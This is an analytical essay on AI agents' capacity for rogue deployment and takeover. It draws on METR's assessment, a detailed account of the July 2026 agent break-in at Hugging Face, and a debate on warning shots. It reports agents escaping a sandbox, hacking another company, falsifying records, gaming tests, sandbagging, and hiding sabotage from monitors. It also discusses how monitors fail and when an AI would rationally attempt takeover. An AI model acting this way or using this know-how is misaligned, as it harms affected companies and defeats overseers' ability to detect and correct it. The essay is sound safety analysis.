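*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, shows how far agents can get with long software projects when progress is easy to check. An agent gets a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see, along with the documentation and some example tests. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. The 25 programs include compression tools, cryptography software and interpreters, which run code written in another programming language.

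Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch thinks an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that would make Opus roughly 6 to 49 times as fast. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for handling dates.

Agents can't yet do this with every program. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Import AI (2026) reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The models may have seen the original code during training. Epoch doubts that this explains most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having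 memorised and failed on some they had apparently memorised.

MirrorCode gives an agent nearly ideal conditions for gradual trial and error, which METR calls hill-climbing. Epoch AI lets the agent run the original program on any input, compare the output with that of its own program, and score its work against the visible tests any number of times. A failed attempt wastes only time and money. About a third of the tests stay hidden, so the agent can't pass by storing a list of right answers.

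### Poor judgment about secrecy

METR found that where hill-climbing was difficult or risky, agents were much weaker and often made critical errors of judgment that a competent person would have been unlikely to make. For example, an agent hiding from a monitor can't safely test whether an action will look suspicious.

Rein collected 32 strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective and half ineffective. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling the two kinds apart. 80,000 Hours adds that the models would presumably do even worse at coming up with strategies themselves.

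This is striking in models that can rebuild a 16,000-line program, but the test was small. Someone who flipped a coin for each strategy would get 20 or more of the 32 right about 11% of the time, so a score near chance doesn't rule out a modest ability. The models may also have lacked information. Rein thought they could exploit many of the weaknesses in the monitoring fairly easily if they knew the right facts, and that some of the weaknesses were far from obvious. A lack of information may protect a company for less time than poor judgment would, because an agent can learn how the company's systems work by reading its documents.

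In practice, agents made less excusable mistakes. They disguised suspicious commands in ways that made the commands more conspicuous, and they gave incoherent justifications. They also drew the monitors' attention by checking that their sabotage had worked, although testing every change is good practice in ordinary programming.

Agents sometimes anticipate what an observer will think. One model obtained the answer key for a task and deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious. Another, faced with a very hard cryptographic puzzle, tried to trick the checking program and designed the trick to erase itself afterwards. Both cases show some skill at deception, but each model had to fool only one check on one occasion, and the cases are public only because someone discovered them.

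### A motive for small deployments

The same cheating is METR's main evidence on motive. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. In another case, it was told to use the older model GPT-3.5, but the account for it had no credit left. Opus noted that the scoring program checked only the output, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead.

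An agent that runs short of computing power could start a rogue deployment for much the same reason, to finish the job it was given. 80,000 Hours considers this the main motive agents had in mid-2026. But an agent that wants extra computers for an afternoon has no reason to build a deployment that would survive for months, and might shut it down itself when the task was over. So METR's evidence on motive applies much more to small deployments than to a takeover attempt, while its evidence on ability applies to both.

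### What the agents could and couldn't do

METR didn't organise its conclusions around the five stages of a takeover attempt, but they match the stages fairly well.

| Stage | Agents inside the companies, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Starting without permission | Plausibly able to, on a small scale, at all four companies |
| Staying unnoticed | Able to hide from casual oversight; unable to hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation |
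| Gathering resources | Able to take roughly the computing power that their human user could use |
| Surviving a response | Unable to withstand a high-priority effort to shut them down |
| Taking and holding control | METR doesn't claim that they could |

Secure AI Now's newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* stresses the last point, saying that agents lacked the strategic judgment and reliability to sustain a rogue deployment through a serious investigation.

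"Plausibly" in the first row means that METR couldn't rule out a small rogue deployment. It did not conclude that one had happened or was likely. METR was more definite that agents "did not have the means" to make a rogue deployment highly robust.

A rogue deployment could try to survive by leaving the company, but it would need the model's weights to do that. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the weights. As of May 2026, Google planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta. An agent without the weights can still run more copies of a model on the company's machines, but the company can find those machines and turn them off.

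### Why hiding is harder than coding

Rein thought Anthropic's monitoring was unlikely to catch any particular rogue action by a badly misaligned Claude. But the agent would have to take many actions to achieve anything significant, and Rein estimated that the company would discover it within a few days, or weeks at most. The company could then find and undo most of what the agent had done.

A monitor can therefore be quite bad and still work in the end. Suppose it notices only 2% of rogue actions. The chance that it misses 100 of them is

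$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

Better agents would make fewer slips, but they would need to be extremely careful to stay hidden. In MirrorCode, failing one test in 2,001 is a near-perfect result. An agent with a one in 2,001 chance of giving itself away with each command would have about a 63% chance of being exposed within 2,001 commands, which would take less than 17 hours at two commands a minute. This overstates the risk of exposure because many commands are harmless, but it shows that an error rate that is excellent on a benchmark could still be too high for an agent trying to stay hidden.

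An agent's past mistakes can also expose it later. If it leaves a suspicious entry in a billing record, an investigator can still find it three weeks later. 80,000 Hours points out that the transcripts, command histories, cloud records and credentials would all have to be consistent with one another. If the agent couldn't alter the records, any cover story would have to fit what it had already done.

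Agents might try to compensate by starting many deployments at once. Suppose each has an even chance of lasting two weeks, which is roughly in line with the more generous end of Rein's estimate. The chance that a given deployment lasts 30 days is then

$$2^{-30/14} \approx 0.23.$$

With ten independent deployments, there is about a 92% chance that at least one lasts the month. But if the company finds all of them as soon as it finds one, the chance that any lasts the month drops to about one in three million, because all ten must go undetected.

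The truth would lie between these extremes, depending on how much the deployments had in common. Because copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, an investigator who found one deployment would have a good idea where to look for the others. Large numbers help agents find a security hole, because only one agent has to succeed, but they may do the agents more harm than good when one agent's failure exposes the rest.

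### How much the companies' response contributed

Rein's exercise put a skilled person in the model's place, which helps somewhat to distinguish the models' weakness from the strength of the safeguards. METR reports that Rein disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The same monitoring would have been very hard for the models to defeat. Much of the protection under routine monitoring therefore came from the models' lack of skill.

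The monitors couldn't see Rein's notes and brainstorming, and METR says they would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had. But companies can monitor a model's written reasoning, which the most advanced models relied on for hard tasks. None of the companies' best models could work through a long series of steps without it. If a model planned its deception in writing, any monitor that read its reasoning would see the plan. This protection works only if the model can't plan silently and the company reads what it writes. It may also be weakening, since AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

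The companies' response matters much more at the later stages. METR concluded that agents couldn't survive a shutdown, but it assumed that the company would make the shutdown a high priority. If nobody looked into an odd bill or unfamiliar machines, even a clumsy rogue deployment might run for a long time. A company could also be slow to act because it depends on its agents. METR found that they were doing significant engineering work, so switching them all off during an investigation would disrupt that work.

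Nobody has tested a highly skilled attacker against a full investigation. Rein tested only monitoring software, with no team of investigators. If a person with the same access would also be caught, the companies could rely on their response even after models stopped making obvious mistakes. If not, safety in early 2026 depended heavily on a weakness in the models that the companies were working to remove, because customers will pay for agents that plan well and notice their own mistakes.

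Companies can improve their defences too. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws Rein found within a day, though Rein suspected another five to 20 basic flaws remained. Better models can also make better monitors, since companies generally use their own models as monitors. But a model might cover for another copy of itself. Companies can test for this by giving the monitor made-up examples of the model misbehaving and seeing whether it reports them. 80,000 Hours says companies mostly didn't consider such collusion a problem yet, so they weren't running these tests on a large scale.

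Anthropic's own case for low risk relies partly on its models' weakness at covert action. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment in all its work, the report judges that catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It lists as a limitation that the models may be better at covert action than Anthropic believes.

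METR staff reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review checks Anthropic's reasoning, so it isn't a second measurement of how well models hide.

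### Whether poor stealth is a binding weak link

METR's findings are good evidence for the weak-link view when a plan requires a large secret operation inside an attentive company. Agents could be excellent at programming and still fail, because programming skill doesn't help them judge which of two plausible plans will look suspicious. A hired or deceived employee might know, but the agents would have to approach that person without giving themselves away, which takes some of the judgment they lack.

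One way agents could avoid the problem is by working somewhere with weaker monitoring. METR studied four large companies that had volunteered for scrutiny, and its conclusions may not apply to a company that keeps poor records or to agents running on rented machines. Agents on rented machines would have fewer people watching them, but they would also lose the accounts and computing power that made the company attractive.

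The other kind of plan needs little secrecy, because the agents use only permissions that people have given them, such as control of a computing budget. METR's assessment covers deployments that people don't know about or haven't permitted, so it provides little evidence about this route. The agents would still have to conceal what they were planning, but they could manage with much less hidden activity at any one time.

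### METR's forecast and later evidence

METR expected its conclusions to go out of date quickly. It forecast that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. METR's access has improved since the pilot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

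Later tests of single models suggest that their strengths grew faster than their weaknesses shrank. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it still made poor choices about which success metrics and information to focus on. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. But Anthropic saw "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2 during a biology exercise (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

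METR's view of automated research has changed more noticeably. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, partly because the evidence showed that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rated the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is indirectly relevant to rogue deployments, because agents that do more of a company's research will probably get wider permissions and more computing power, and people will find it harder to check everything they do.

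Anthropic has also become slightly less confident. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company raised the rating because it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because it had new evidence that the models had become good at hiding.

None of these later tests repeats Rein's exercise with the 32 strategies, so they don't show whether models have become better at judging covert plans. The closest thing to an update is *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, where Rein (2026) wrote in October that current AI systems still seemed relatively bad at concealing misbehavior from human reviewers, because agents in recent incidents had left plenty of traces. That is encouraging, but incidents are discovered through such traces, so an agent that hid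 its misbehavior well would be missing from the sample.

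## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and no person had told them to. METR had forecast after its early-2026 study that rogue deployments could become much more robust within months. OpenAI had launched these agents but didn't know they were attacking another company, so this was only partly a rogue deployment.

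### The test and the break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to get a "flag", a secret piece of text that proves the attack worked. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to get the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

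Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. But the agents shared a store of software packages, and they found a way to leave messages for each other there.

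| Dates in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 – July 4 | Took control of the shared software store and overloaded it | OpenAI staff got an alert on June 27 but let the test run |
| July 5–7 | | OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the agents' messages, and restarted testing |
| July 8–9 | Set up new message boards and reached the internet | |
| July 10–11 | Found login details and broke into Hugging Face | |
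| July 12–13 | Many stopped running, and activity fell | Hugging Face cut off the rest |
| July 16–21 | Gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |

The agents got into Hugging Face by combining login details left exposed online with security flaws they discovered themselves. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

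The most detailed account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them very long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that this may have made the attackers look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, which Fortune (2026) gives as July 7 to 13.

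### How the agents divided the work

About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board up to July 13. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had joined.

The next morning, the founder met an agent that had the same task but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder handed its notes to this agent, which became the main coordinator of the agents' efforts to cheat on the test. The coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents often passed on parts of their work, and when the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

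The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts but had coordinators of its own. One agent found working login details and posted them for the others. It then found a first way to get data out of Hugging Face, which another agent reproduced and shared. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join, and many specialised in one part of the attack.

Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it normally learned nothing about how the grading worked. A few agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had stopped, although this could have spoiled their own results. The coordinator later appointed recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to try riskier experiments. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but it seems to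 have gone ahead after another agent told it that its own chances were already ruined and that the result would help hundreds.

This willingness had limits. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the grading set up a way to do so, but removed it minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its own score was too high.

The agents also coordinated clumsily. They had a rule that others could veto a risky step, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an action it didn't intend. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

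### Cooperation in place of reliability

Most of the agents' actions failed. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, and skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that "Most actions went nowhere". Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) also reports that most of them failed, but that together they opened a way through.

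A simple calculation shows how agents that usually fail can succeed as a group. Suppose an attack needs five separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone makes all five with probability $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. Now let 300 agents work on every problem and share what they find. The group needs only one success per discovery, so its chance of making all five is

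$$\left(1 - 0.99^{300}\right)^5 \approx 0.78.$$

Nearly all the improvement comes from sharing discoveries, since the individual agents are no more reliable. If the same 300 agents worked separately, the chance that any one of them would make all five discoveries would be about one in 33 million.

Sharing works this well only if the agents can recognise a success and pass it on. They could do this for much of the hacking, and once one agent had posted a stolen password, any other could use it. Agents also learned from each other's failures. One volunteered for an experiment that might crash its system and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others had posted warnings on the board not to repeat the experiment.

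The group also made up for its members' limited endurance. The founder's work continued after it handed over its notes, and agents that lost recent memory in a system restart could still read what they had posted on the board. In one project, the agent responsible for a file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate waited, announced a countdown to give others time to object, and then put a backup in place. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate.

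Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. These included building altered versions of the programs the agents were supposed to attack, and working out part of how the grading program ran. But the investigators couldn't test this comparison by giving a single agent the same amount of time. The group was also looking for a general way to beat the grading and never found one. The investigators find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

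### A false belief about the grading

The agents could have received full marks with a much simpler cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had figured out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader, which OpenAI wasn't actually using, would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't captured in the intended way.

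The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it. Many of the agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

The belief was understandable, since the agents had a published source for it. Their mistake was not testing it properly, even though hundreds of them worked for several days. A person in charge of that many volunteers would probably have had a few submit the flag and focused on finding out whether they passed. The coordinator tried to learn this from its experiments, but the investigators didn't see it succeed.

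The group was quite good at correcting its mistakes when it had evidence of them. After the agents noticed that their systems sometimes restarted, one confidently predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly said so. A later agent built an automatic log of when restarts happened. The agents got no such feedback about grading, because an agent that submitted its answer never came back to say how it had done.

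Having 700 agents instead of one doesn't help if they all rely on the same false belief. The 78% figure above holds only if agents fail independently, but newcomers to the board read that the grader was strict and planned around it. A plan for taking power would depend on many beliefs that could be wrong in this way, such as beliefs about what a government would do next.

### How the attack ended

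At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The 11 coordinators that an AI analysis identified as most important to the attack were all gone by early that morning. The investigators don't know why, but they think some outside process probably ended the runs. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been trying to stop the attack, because it didn't connect its agents with Hugging Face until July 20.

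The agents controlled machines at Hugging Face, but the models directing them still ran on OpenAI's computers. When OpenAI's systems ended a run, that agent stopped, regardless of the access it had gained elsewhere. The agents were also already putting less effort into the attack, because they had found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them with the grading.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13, and some didn't seem to understand what was happening. One found that a service had stopped responding, guessed that it was overloaded with traffic, and decided to wait for it to recover. Another recognised that its stolen login no longer worked and reported this to the board. Mistaking a lockout for a busy server would be a serious error for agents trying to survive a response.

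Unlike the simulated network in AISI's test, Hugging Face had real defenders, who used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. They acted effectively, but by their own account only after the agents had been inside for about two and a half days. If 10,000 of the agents' actions failed before the lockout, each failure had roughly a one in 10,000 chance of ending the attack. At that rate, even the agent in the hypothetical 32-step break-in that got only 70% of its tries right would finish more than 99% of the time. This is a crude estimate from a single incident, and many of the failures happened outside Hugging Face's systems, where its defenders couldn't see them. Still, each failure was far less likely to end the attack than in that example, where chances of 5% and 20% made a large difference.

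OpenAI took longer to notice. The main message board appeared on July 8, and the alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, after agents had broken into some of OpenAI's own research systems. Those 11 days fit Rein's estimate for Anthropic of a few days, or weeks at most, even though these agents were conspicuous.

The July 19 break-in also shows how one group of agents can benefit another. Some of the agents ran on a different research model, and they regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared store. Once OpenAI responded, it acted quickly. In the first hours of July 20 it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. But they later found one more version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

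### Was weak containment to blame?

Several critics thought the incident showed more about OpenAI's precautions than about its models. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says that the AI was given a task and cheated, and that it hadn't gone rogue or invented a new kind of hacking. Woodward calls it "probably slightly reckless" to have let it get so far. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI wasn't already monitoring agents' whole sequences of actions. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security company, thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world completely, though Saxe didn't know the details of the setup.

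OpenAI's later report gives these critics more evidence. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the software store since May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this activity that month. In June, responders linked an alert to the test and saw that agents were using the store to communicate, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. The managers responsible for security incidents didn't learn how significant the messages were. OpenAI then restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of the store.

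Training may have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that its research model was sometimes rewarded during training for solutions it reached by getting around the limits of its environment, and that such probing became more common as training went on. This helps explain why agents built a new message board within about two days of OpenAI erasing the old one.

Weak containment only partly explains the incident, though. The agents got out by finding flaws in the store's software that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the attack very sophisticated and notes that the maker has credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws, though the agents may not have used all of them. Saxe also described the testing itself as normal practice, but thought models had become capable enough for a failed test to harm real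 systems.

Better safeguards might be especially effective against groups. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and software that it uses in its coding product, and agents' tendency to attack other systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. If a safeguard like this left only three of the 300 agents in the calculation above, their chance of making all five discoveries would be

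$$\left(1 - 0.99^{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.00000002,$$

or about one in 43 million. A modest number of cooperative agents can therefore be much less dangerous than a large one. But these experiments measured agents that were trying to pass a test. Agents that wanted power might ignore an instruction to stay within bounds.

### Two readings of the incident

On one reading, the agents made up for their individual unreliability through numbers and persistence. They got into a real company despite thousands of failures, and each agent could use what the others learned. This is good evidence for the routing-around view at the starting stage. It also suggests that poor error recovery and limited endurance may not hold back agents that can share results, hand over unfinished work and try many approaches at once.

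The group also held together surprisingly well. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack, although many recognised that it was out of bounds. Only three to six agents in all the transcripts seem to have considered alerting people, and none did. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that nobody did would have been less than 0.1%. It would be very hard to keep everyone quiet in a human conspiracy of that size. However, some agents said they saw no way to report the problem, so giving them an easy way to report it might change the result.

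On the other reading, the incident was short because the agents had poor judgment and depended on OpenAI's computers. They attacked a company because of a mistaken belief about their test, misread the response and stopped when their runs ended. They also didn't have to gather the resources that made cooperation possible, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and was paying for them. A group working outside a company couldn't count on that support.

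The first reading explains how the agents got in, and the second explains much of why they didn't stay. But the short duration is weaker evidence about a takeover attempt than it looks, because the agents weren't trying to stay. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grading or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They worked hard to get past automatic security checks but seldom thought about hiding from people, so the incident doesn't show how well they could hide from investigators if they tried.

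The same analysis found that 66 of the 100 were more broadly interested in getting hold of shared computers or login details. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. But if they are roughly right, many agents were gathering more resources than they immediately needed, which would be useful practice for a takeover attempt even though their final goal was only a test score.

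Cooperation made up for unreliable work when the agents could see whether something had worked, but it didn't correct their mistaken belief about the grading. A similar group attempting a takeover would probably run into the same problem when trying to survive a determined response, because it would have to guess a lot.

### Other incidents in 2026

*A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) lists other cases from security tests, including models from Anthropic and Google that each broke into three outside organisations. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes crude, failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. It notes similarities to earlier activity but doesn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI's agents. Canada saw no sign that anyone had compromised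 its systems, according to *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (Reuters, 2026).

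## Whether failed attempts would come before a successful one

Hugging Face caught the agents that broke in, and AI companies could learn from the episode. Early takeover attempts might also be clumsy failures that give people time to prepare for a competent one. Uneven abilities seem to make this more likely, since an AI with serious weaknesses should often fail. But an AI that knew its own weaknesses could delay its attempt until they no longer mattered.

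### The exchange under Hubinger's post

AI safety researchers argued about this in the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020). Hubinger expected the first very advanced AIs to be very similar, because training a model costs far more than running copies of it and because competitors tend to copy what has already worked. If the first of these AIs had hidden goals that its developers missed, its copies and close relatives could all wait for the best moment and then turn on people together, leaving no chance to recover. Hubinger therefore thought this kind of deception would probably come without a "warning shot", an early failure that alerts people to the danger.

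Rohin Shah replied that Hubinger's story required AIs to jump suddenly from barely being able to deceive anyone to coordinating a successful takeover. Shah expected gradual progress, and therefore failures along the way. For instance, an AI might try to deceive people and get caught, or, if its developer was about to replace it, it might try a plan it knew was unlikely to work.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered that no jump was needed. In Kokotajlo's account, three skills could all improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether you could currently take over. But if AIs get good at deception and at judging their own chances first, they will hold back until they are likely to win, and the first attempt anyone sees will succeed. Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side. The captain may never see a failed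 mutiny, even though the crew's anger and strength grew slowly.

Shah accepted that the mutiny comparison might hold for takeover itself, but didn't think this mattered much because smaller failures would still come first. People often deceive each other without waiting until they can rule the world, and Shah saw no reason for AIs to be different. Kokotajlo thought some smaller deceptions were plausible but pointed out that they tend to be punished. A company that caught its AI taking money would probably shut it down, so a patient AI would have reason to avoid small betrayals too.

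Shah then gave rough probabilities for different kinds of warning, assuming that AI abilities grow without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs can do each level of damage.

| What an AI does | Shah's probability of seeing it |
|---|---|
| Minor damage, such as a cleaning robot that knowingly hides dust under a rug | 95% |
| Something comparable to a crime, such as embezzling a company's money | 90% |
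| Major damage, such as blowing up a building after hiding the plan from its users | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

Even Shah, the main opponent of Kokotajlo's view, thus thought a failed takeover attempt was unlikely. They disagreed more about smaller failures. Kokotajlo expected some but thought they would make people only moderately more careful, while Shah thought they could make them much more careful.

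Events since then fit Shah's expectation about smaller failures. In 2026, agents cheated on tests, falsified records and broke into companies, long before any model could plausibly take over. But these agents were mostly trying to finish a task, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether a power-seeking AI would be equally careless.

### When trying beats waiting

An AI that wants power has to choose between trying now and holding back. Let success be worth 1 to it and failure 0. Let $p$ be its chance of success if it tries now, and let $w$ be the value of waiting, which is the chance that its goals win later if it does nothing yet. Trying is the better choice when

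$$p > w.$$

An AI may have reason to attempt a takeover whenever its odds are better now than they would be if it waited. Suppose an AI expects its developer to replace or retrain it soon. It thinks it has a 6% chance of lasting with its goals intact until it is much more capable, and a 50% chance of succeeding if it does. Waiting then gives it a 3% chance of success ($0.06 \times 0.5 = 0.03$), so it should try now even if its odds are only 5%. An AI can therefore judge its chances perfectly and still make an attempt that will probably fail.

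Hubinger answered that if AIs are much alike, the replacement will probably have similar goals, so the old model loses little by being replaced. With a 60% chance that some successor shares its goals, waiting is worth $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so an AI with a 5% chance of success should wait. Shah asked why different models would end up with the same misaligned goals, even if developers trained them in similar ways. Tests of ability can't settle that question, because it depends on the models' goals and whether those goals require a model to achieve them itself.

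Failure may also be worth more than 0, for example if nobody notices it and the AI can try again. If failure leaves the AI with a remaining chance $g$, trying is better when

$$p + (1-p)g > w, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{w-g}{1-g}.$$

With $w = 0.3$ and $g = 0$, the AI needs a 30% chance of success to justify an attempt. If it would lose very little by failing, so that $g = 0.28$, it needs less than 3%. This supports Shah's view of smaller failures. Even a patient AI has little reason to avoid minor misbehavior that risks almost nothing, and developers will catch some of these attempts.

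The agents in the July incident weren't seeking power, but they behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. For the riskiest experiments, they recruited the agents with the least budget left to lose.

### How misjudgment changes the choice

An AI decides whether to attempt a takeover based on its estimate of its chances, which may be badly wrong. If its chances are 5% now and the value of waiting is 0.3, it should wait, but it will try if it believes its current chances are 40%. Kokotajlo's argument depends on AIs not making this mistake.

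Overconfidence doesn't always lead to an early attempt, though, because an overconfident AI may also overrate its future chances. If it doubles a 5% chance now and a 30% chance later, it compares 10% with 60% and still waits. It tries too early only if it overrates its present chances by so much more than its future ones that waiting no longer seems worthwhile. Extreme overconfidence would have this effect because chances can't exceed 100%, so an AI that already puts its chances at 99% would see almost nothing to gain from waiting.

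Among many AIs, the first to try will tend to be the one that overrates itself most. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In one simulation from a forum, 1,000 AIs each estimated how many years of preparation a takeover would need. The right answer was ten years, and the estimates varied around it with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, far too early. With only ten AIs, it most often came after about 7.5 years.

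The simulation assumes that each AI errs independently. Copies of one model would probably make much the same error, so 1,000 copies of three models might behave more like three AIs than 1,000. Hubinger's similar AIs would therefore produce fewer stray early attempts. They could still all make the same mistake, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did about how OpenAI would grade them. Many copies might then join in one failed attempt, which would be harder to overlook and could do much more damage.

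### Whether models know their own chances

Several experiments have asked language models to predict their own success, mostly on programming tasks. The most relevant to the choice between trying and waiting is *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). It asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before having them do the tasks. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed. Most could tell to some extent which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Claude models, which seemed to be improving.

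In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and could decline any contract. It had a 50% chance of being able to do each task, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

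Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, which was the right proportion, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly zero profit. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, since they got only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete.

The models' choices were also approximately rational, given what they believed about their chances. This suggests that a model that wrongly believed it would win a takeover attempt wouldn't hold back out of general caution. Many of the larger models were somewhat risk-averse, so they would need somewhat better odds than $p > w$ requires. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning for these two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction.

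In the third experiment, the models worked on 499 longer programming tasks and made a new prediction after every action. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked through a task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 harder programming tasks. After one copy of a model attempted a task, another copy reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct. Other copies made estimates before the work started or partway through. The last two rows of the table show how often a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%.

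| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
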